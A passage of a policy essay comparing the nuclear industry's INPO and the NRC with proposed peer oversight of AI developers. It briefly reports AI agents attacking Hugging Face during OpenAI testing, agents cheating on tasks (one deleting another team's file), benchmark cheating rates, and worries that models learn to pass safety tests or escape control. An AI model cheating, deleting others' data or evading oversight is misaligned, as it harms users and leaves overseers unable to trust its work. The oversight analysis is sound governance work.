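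The correspondence shows that INPO asked the company itself to give the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman, and Austin's cover letter to the NRC followed within three weeks. A commissioner at the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988) wrote that August that INPO had requested the letter's disclosure. Trout, citing Rees's book, says that INPO orchestrated the firing of the two top executives by leaking damning information to the NRC, but Pate had little need to leak a letter that he was asking the company to hand over. *Changing Business as Usual*, which also draws on Rees, describes INPO and the NRC as cooperating closely and mentions no leak. Private conversations may have taken place as well, since a senior NRC official had telephoned a member of INPO's panel in September to criticise the recovery plan.

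Without the shutdown, peer pressure probably would not have worked, or at least not soon. INPO had been warning the company for 27 months when the order came, and the executives had argued with it or reorganised around it. The NRC's letters and its first fine had failed too. The decisive power was the power to stop the reactors, which only the NRC had. Using it ended the dangerous conduct at once and made each further month of denial cost the company money. INPO contributed by insisting to the board that the trouble lay in head office. The NRC had also rejected the company's attempt to blame the plant, at a public meeting in September 1987, but the top executives left only after Pate's letter. If the reactors had still been running and earning money, the board could have set that letter aside like the earlier ones.

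INPO's judgment looks doubtful on one point. Pate objected to the many checkers the company was placing outside the normal chain of command, because he thought they undermined the managers who ought to be responsible. He believed the General Electric engineers had probably made the operators behave worse. He may have been right, but those engineers reported the operators to the NRC, after years of visits by INPO's teams.

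### Davis-Besse

INPO and the NRC both saw trouble at Peach Bottom long before the crisis there, but the industry and the NRC both missed the damage at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose stuck valve had foreshadowed Three Mile Island. On March 5, 2002, maintenance workers found a football-sized hole in the head of the reactor vessel, the heavy lid that helps keep radioactive material in. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten into the steel. The hole caused no accident, but the lid is part of one of the three barriers between the fuel and the outside world, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The GAO called the damage the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since 1979.

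There had been signs of the corrosion in 1999, when workers had to clean deposits off the air coolers in the reactor building nine times, after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the owner, FirstEnergy, admitted its staff had recognised each problem without seeing what the problems meant together. The NRC had let FirstEnergy delay a shutdown during which it would check the vessel head for cracked tubes, and leakage from those tubes turned out to be the cause of the corrosion. The NRC later fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million.

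A task force concluded that the damage at Davis-Besse was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force listed among the causes that the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up on relevant operating experience. Two similar cases of corrosion had occurred in 1987. The finding is awkward for INPO, because half of INPO's work is circulating operating experience and checking that plants act on it. INPO's grades for Davis-Besse before the damage was discovered would be good evidence of what its evaluators could see, but INPO keeps its grades confidential.

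The case reflects no better on the NRC, and it weakens the idea that two inspectorates give double protection. Suppose that each one misses a dangerous fault one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same fault only one time in a hundred. But if they read the same event reports and share a belief about what acid can do to steel, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the chance that both miss one could be close to one in ten. The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times criticised both bodies for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and scepticism.

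### Could INPO manage without the NRC?

Devanney thinks the plants would run no worse if the NRC disappeared tomorrow, because INPO would make sure of it. He argues that INPO's inspectors are experienced plant operators who know where to look for problems and whose own industry suffers if they miss one, while the NRC's inspectors mostly focus on paperwork. He describes a university reactor manager who planted a harmless error in his documents before each NRC visit so that the inspector would have something to find. The manager worried more about his insurer's inspectors. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, partly agrees about INPO. He told Camacho that its process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

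Devanney admires INPO but complains that the big utilities control it, that it has no competitors, that it has become obsessed with paperwork, and that it never weighs safety against cost. He proposes that inspection firms compete for plants' business and report to the insurers.

Nieh's remark supports the claim that INPO examines plants more closely than the NRC does, but it doesn't show that utilities would act on INPO's findings if nobody could shut them down. At Peach Bottom, one utility did not act on them. Trout reports that Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees argued in 1997 that a standing threat of more regulation is crucial to keeping self-regulation going. The shutdown order dealt with a single bad company, while this threat gives the well-run companies a reason to keep paying for INPO and pressing the others, since they will all face tougher rules if INPO fails.

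Utilities have also behaved differently where the government left them to regulate themselves. When political opposition stalled regulation of coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations, the Environmental Protection Agency relied on a voluntary plan drawn up by a utility group. *Changing Business as Usual* recounts how a dam in eastern Tennessee gave way in 2008 and released more than a billion gallons of ash. A voluntary plan is much weaker than INPO, so the comparison is inconclusive, but it suggests that being a utility does not in itself make a company careful.

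Congress helped create even the shared fate that Devanney relies on. In 1975 it amended the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, to make all operators help pay for an accident at any one plant if the damage exceeds that plant's own insurance. Devanney calls this a suicide pact. The amendment came more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, yet the utilities created INPO only after it, so shared liability was evidently not enough to make them act until they had seen an accident.

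### The reactor startups and a weaker NRC

A partial test began in 2026. Nine companies were taking part in a Department of Energy programme to get new types of reactor running quickly. In April, Camacho found that only one, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Most of the others were undecided. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join, and four gave no answer. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, said that newcomers question any cost that doesn't directly help them make money. Newcomers have also never run a plant that INPO helped to improve.

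An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors, the very small reactors that Aalo and other companies want to sell. Aalo's decision about private oversight therefore depends partly on what the NRC does first.

TerraPower went further in July, when it became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a member. It joined as an operator to support the plant it is building in Wyoming, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). The NRC had approved its construction permit in March, and it plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. Because TerraPower was already going through NRC licensing when it joined, its membership is weak evidence about whether firms would join INPO without a regulator.

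Executive orders in 2025 put the NRC's rulemaking under the president's budget office, told the agency to license reactors faster, and asked it to consult the Defense and Energy departments about radiation limits. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* recommends that Congress or a future administration restore the agency's earlier independence. The NRC is also moving resources from oversight to licensing, and Nieh has defended a plan for fewer plant inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If Gunningham and Rees are right, this reasoning is risky, because INPO's success in building that culture depended partly on NRC oversight.

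Several years of these cuts could help separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. If INPO kept up its work and plants that the NRC inspected less often did as well as before, Devanney's view would gain support. Researchers would have to count small faults, because accidents are too rare. If the yearly chance of a serious accident at each of 93 reactors rose tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the country would still expect slightly less than one such accident in a decade. Ten years without one would therefore be very weak evidence that the plants were as safe as before.

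A researcher could get an answer sooner from INPO's past grades, by finding plants that INPO marked down while the NRC was satisfied and checking whether they improved before the NRC raised concerns. There may be few such plants. Trout reports that ratings of reactor sites by the industry's liability insurer correlate with both the NRC's reports and an INPO safety index, which suggests that the two bodies often find problems at the same plants. Comparing startups that join INPO with those that don't would be easier, but companies that volunteer for an intrusive inspection are likely to be more careful already.

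## Whether AI developers share the conditions that INPO relied on

Comparisons of AI with nuclear technology often focus on nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early atomic era, strategy between rival powers, international agreements and, more recently, domestic safety regulation. Hatz found the works on domestic regulation quite optimistic that AI rules could build on proven methods. Critics of the analogy object that AI is general-purpose software, that it changes quickly and that private companies dominate it. Hatz answers that working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. The same approach is sensible for INPO, which relied on several separate conditions. AI developers may share some of them and could create others.

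### Competition and antitrust

Most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, and state regulators set their prices. A utility in Ohio could explain a valve failure to one in Pennsylvania without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, so an honest account of a failure may help a rival. For example, a full explanation of how a company's training method taught a model to cheat would reveal a good deal about how the company trains its models.

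Utilities kept sharing information through INPO even after many states, from the 1990s onwards, ended their monopolies by opening power generation to competition. But electricity is the same product whoever makes it, so plant managers still had few secrets that would help a competitor.

AI developers could instead use inspectors who do not work for a competitor. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two people from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data after they raised questions about what they had seen. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.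 In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

These arrangements protect trade secrets, but they lose one benefit of INPO's practice of borrowing its members' engineers. Those engineers can use what they learn to improve their own plants when they return, whereas METR's staff have no frontier model of their own to improve. Developers would have to learn from written reports instead. They already share some information about outsiders' attacks through the Frontier Model Forum, but it would be much better evidence of INPO-style sharing if one of them told its rivals about a fault in its own training while they still had time to check theirs.

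Antitrust law is a further obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the chemical industry, King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties an industry can impose on its own members. Good motives may not protect an agreement from these rules. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that the ban protected public safety.

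Developers probably run little antitrust risk by circulating reports of past failures. They would run more by agreeing to hold back a model or by shutting out a company that refused inspection, and a peer body would most want those powers in a crisis. The founders of SAFA could resolve much of this uncertainty before they launch by asking the Justice Department whether it would challenge their plan. Congress could also pass an exemption.

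### Shared fate

After Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania family that no longer trusted its utility still had to buy electricity from it, whereas a business that stops trusting one AI developer can switch to another. An accident at one developer might therefore bring the others new customers, and the four careful firms in the earlier example would have much less reason to pay for inspectors.

On the other hand, a government may restrict all developers at once, a risk that a developer will miss if it thinks only about customers. Government pressure on Anthropic in June 2026 soon extended to OpenAI.

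A catastrophe may not have to come first. The utilities acted only after Three Mile Island, but AI developers have already reacted to smaller incidents. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. By then they were also planning SAFA with Google. However, each company may have been more worried about its own models than about the other's. An incident that clearly involved only one developer would be a better test. If its rivals gained customers and faced no new restrictions, the developers would not be hostages of each other in Rees's sense.

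### Common measures

Nuclear operators track many of the same things, such as unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses, and engineers understand most of the ways a reactor can fail. Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, argues that AI has nothing comparable for the gravest risk, because there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests. She thinks people are talking about auditing and verification before the science can support them.

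The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan on December 1, 2026, shows how extensively AI models can be ranked on common tests. It has 17 sets of tests and reports on 78 models. One set measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.0 percent and 62.8 percent, respectively.

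Gray Swan's margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences in rank mean little. The difference between 4.1 and 62.8 percent is far larger than that margin. INPO's five grades require roughly this much precision, and INPO relies heavily on judgment to assign them.

Combining the tests into one grade would be harder. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, but they did worse than the leaders on cheating, so somebody would have to decide how much each hazard counts. Testers also disagree on how to measure cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found it in 37.1 percent of successful attempts at a set of cybersecurity tasks, while an earlier government audit had found it in 0.3 percent of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. The two figures have different denominators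 and come from different methods. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on tests someone built.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It says it pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. INPO's permanent inspectors do not have this conflict of interest in the same form. A peer body could rely less on such scores by grading companies as well as models. For instance, it could check whether a developer investigated its last serious incident and fixed the cause. INPO examines utilities in much this way, and these checks do not require a complete science of AI control.

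Two teams could check whether the scores are good enough for grading by writing separate tests for the same hazard and comparing how the tests rank the same models. They could then see whether the models that both teams ranked low caused more trouble in use. Agreement between the teams would not be enough, since both might miss the same danger.

### What safety does to earnings

An idle nuclear plant costs its owner almost as much as a running one. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor stops for a day and electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour, the owner loses $960,000 in sales. Much of what INPO recommends prevents such stoppages, so a utility can profit from following its advice even if the plant never comes close to an accident. By contrast, an AI developer that delays a model for another month of testing can lose customers to its rivals during that time.

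The contrast with nuclear power is smaller for everyday faults. Businesses do not want agents that delete other teams' files, and a developer that reduces cheating by its models also improves its product. This may be part of why some companies have brought their models' cheating rates so low. Commercial interest gives developers much less reason to guard against rare disasters or misuse by customers, since a model that helps someone make a weapon can still be excellent at writing software. For these risks, peer inspectors would ask members to give up revenue, as INPO sometimes did when it persuaded a utility to delay starting a reactor.

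The decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic to slow some training are evidence that developers will accept a disadvantage after a scare. It would be harder for a company to hold back a finished model because of a peer's warning while a competitor releases a similar one. If developers did that several times, the objection based on competition would be much weaker.

### Secrecy and the OpenAI dismissals

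INPO's secrecy encourages candour, but the public never learns which plants did badly. The NRC's access to INPO's reports and its own published findings make this secrecy easier to accept. An AI peer body with the same secrecy but no such regulator would leave outsiders with very little information about how developers perform. King and Lenox warn that membership in an industry programme can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless firms look alike.

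A dispute at OpenAI shows that getting candour from employees is already a problem. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

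These statements do not show whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule or punished people for being frank with an outside evaluator. Either way, employees who read about the case could reasonably hesitate to tell an inspector about a problem. Developers could reduce that hesitation by publishing clear rules on what staff may say to evaluators and protecting anyone who follows them. Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, the public cannot judge whether such rules would have prevented this dispute.

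Developers do not have to be as secretive as INPO. Anthropic says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, while details that could help criminals or competitors will stay private. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shows that a developer can admit investigators and let them publish, although the attack was already public and OpenAI had less to hide. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The developer still chooses its evaluators, and until a law requires outside evaluation, it can stop inviting them.

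### Foreign developers and downloadable models

INPO covers every American reactor operator, but an American AI body could not count on covering every important AI developer. Chinese companies make many of the strongest models whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help. If an inspector later finds a dangerous fault, the developer cannot recall the copies.

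Downloadable models are easier to test, since outsiders can examine them without asking permission. The four downloadable models in Gray Swan's cheating test scored between 16.6 and 44.1 percent. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which companies keep on their own servers, did worse, so a body that dealt only with downloadable models would miss some of the worst performers. SAFA's founders, by contrast, expected to start without many developers of open models.

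Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, drew on interviews and seven American security regimes to compare ways of getting developers to protect their models from theft and misuse. They rated the likelihood of compliance as high under government-enforced standards and medium-low under voluntary industry certification, though they thought companies might follow rules more sincerely after helping to write them. These ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than measured results. Even a federal rule would be hard to enforce against a developer in China.

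The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), INPO's international counterpart, partly addresses the problem of reaching operators outside the United States. An AI equivalent would be more useful if Chinese developers joined it and admitted its inspectors. If they refused, American companies could still improve their own safety but would keep asking why they should accept delays that their Chinese competitors avoid.

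### What government can do now

The federal government has shown that it can keep a frontier model off the market, but it has no equivalent of the NRC's licensing system. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Commerce Department still imposed export controls on June 12 that kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes the result as licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

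State laws set clearer duties but carry weaker penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

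The NRC's use of its powers is easier to predict than government action against AI developers. When the NRC shut Peach Bottom, it acted under an established legal standard, and the company knew what requirements it had to meet before restarting. An AI developer can guess that the government might stop its model, but cannot reliably predict what conduct would lead to that. This makes the threat less useful to a peer body, which needs to be able to tell a failing member what will happen if it ignores advice. The uncertainty may still have encouraged companies to organise, because they wanted something more predictable.

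*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues that critics should compare private standards with regulation as it works in practice. The paper calls voluntary standards a promising "second-best" because experts can revise them quickly and companies can adopt them across borders. It concedes that such standards are not binding and that industry may capture the process of setting them.

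Courts could give AI developers a reason to follow a peer body's voluntary standards, whether or not they are members. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was liable for lacking a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. A judge might similarly treat the peer body's safety standard as evidence of what a reasonable AI developer should have done. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the damages from a large enough disaster could exceed what the company can pay. A useful test of public enforcement will come when a developer refuses to fix a serious failure that an auditor has reported, and a public authority has to decide whether to act.

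### Lessons from oil and chemicals

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the federal government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, which punished even companies with no connection to BP's well. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the spill, said that any body based on INPO would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal. Morris, the utility executive, thought such a body would have spread lessons about well pressure long before the accident.

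The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, although the commission had advised keeping any safety institute separate from that lobby. The Center supports outside audits of companies' safety management systems and collects information on incidents, which is much less intrusive than INPO's peer inspections and grades. New federal safety rules arrived at about the same time, so it would be hard to credit any later improvement to the Center alone. The Center's origin is more informative, because it shows that companies did not build a close copy of INPO even after a disaster that hurt the whole industry.

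The chemical industry provides better evidence about results. Its trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, when the industry's reputation was still suffering from the 1984 accident in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they assessed their own progress, chose their own targets and faced no outside inspection. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for poor performance.

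King and Lenox tested the programme with pollution reports that companies had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless solvent. They estimated how much each facility would normally emit given its size and industry, and measured how far it was above or below that amount. This let them compare a large dye factory with other dye factories instead of with a small maker of industrial gases.

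Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than similar non-members when the programme began, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the negative effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, but they still found no benefit. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, but members did not. One possible explanation is that the programme turned public attention towards companies outside it. The study shows that members can do no better than their competitors even when an industry has a shared bad reputation, a famous disaster and a detailed code. It does not prove that Responsible Care was useless, because it measured pollution and not accidents, and its models explained only a small part of the variation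 between firms.

King and Lenox suggest three reasons why INPO did better: it had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could punish a company that took advantage of the others. Like the utilities, frontier AI developers are few in number, but they compete far more intensely, and the government's power over them is much less settled.

By 2002 the association had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. That research was possible because the law required companies to report their emissions to a public database.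 There is no comparable record of AI developers' failures, but the incident reports that states now require could start one if officials let researchers see them.
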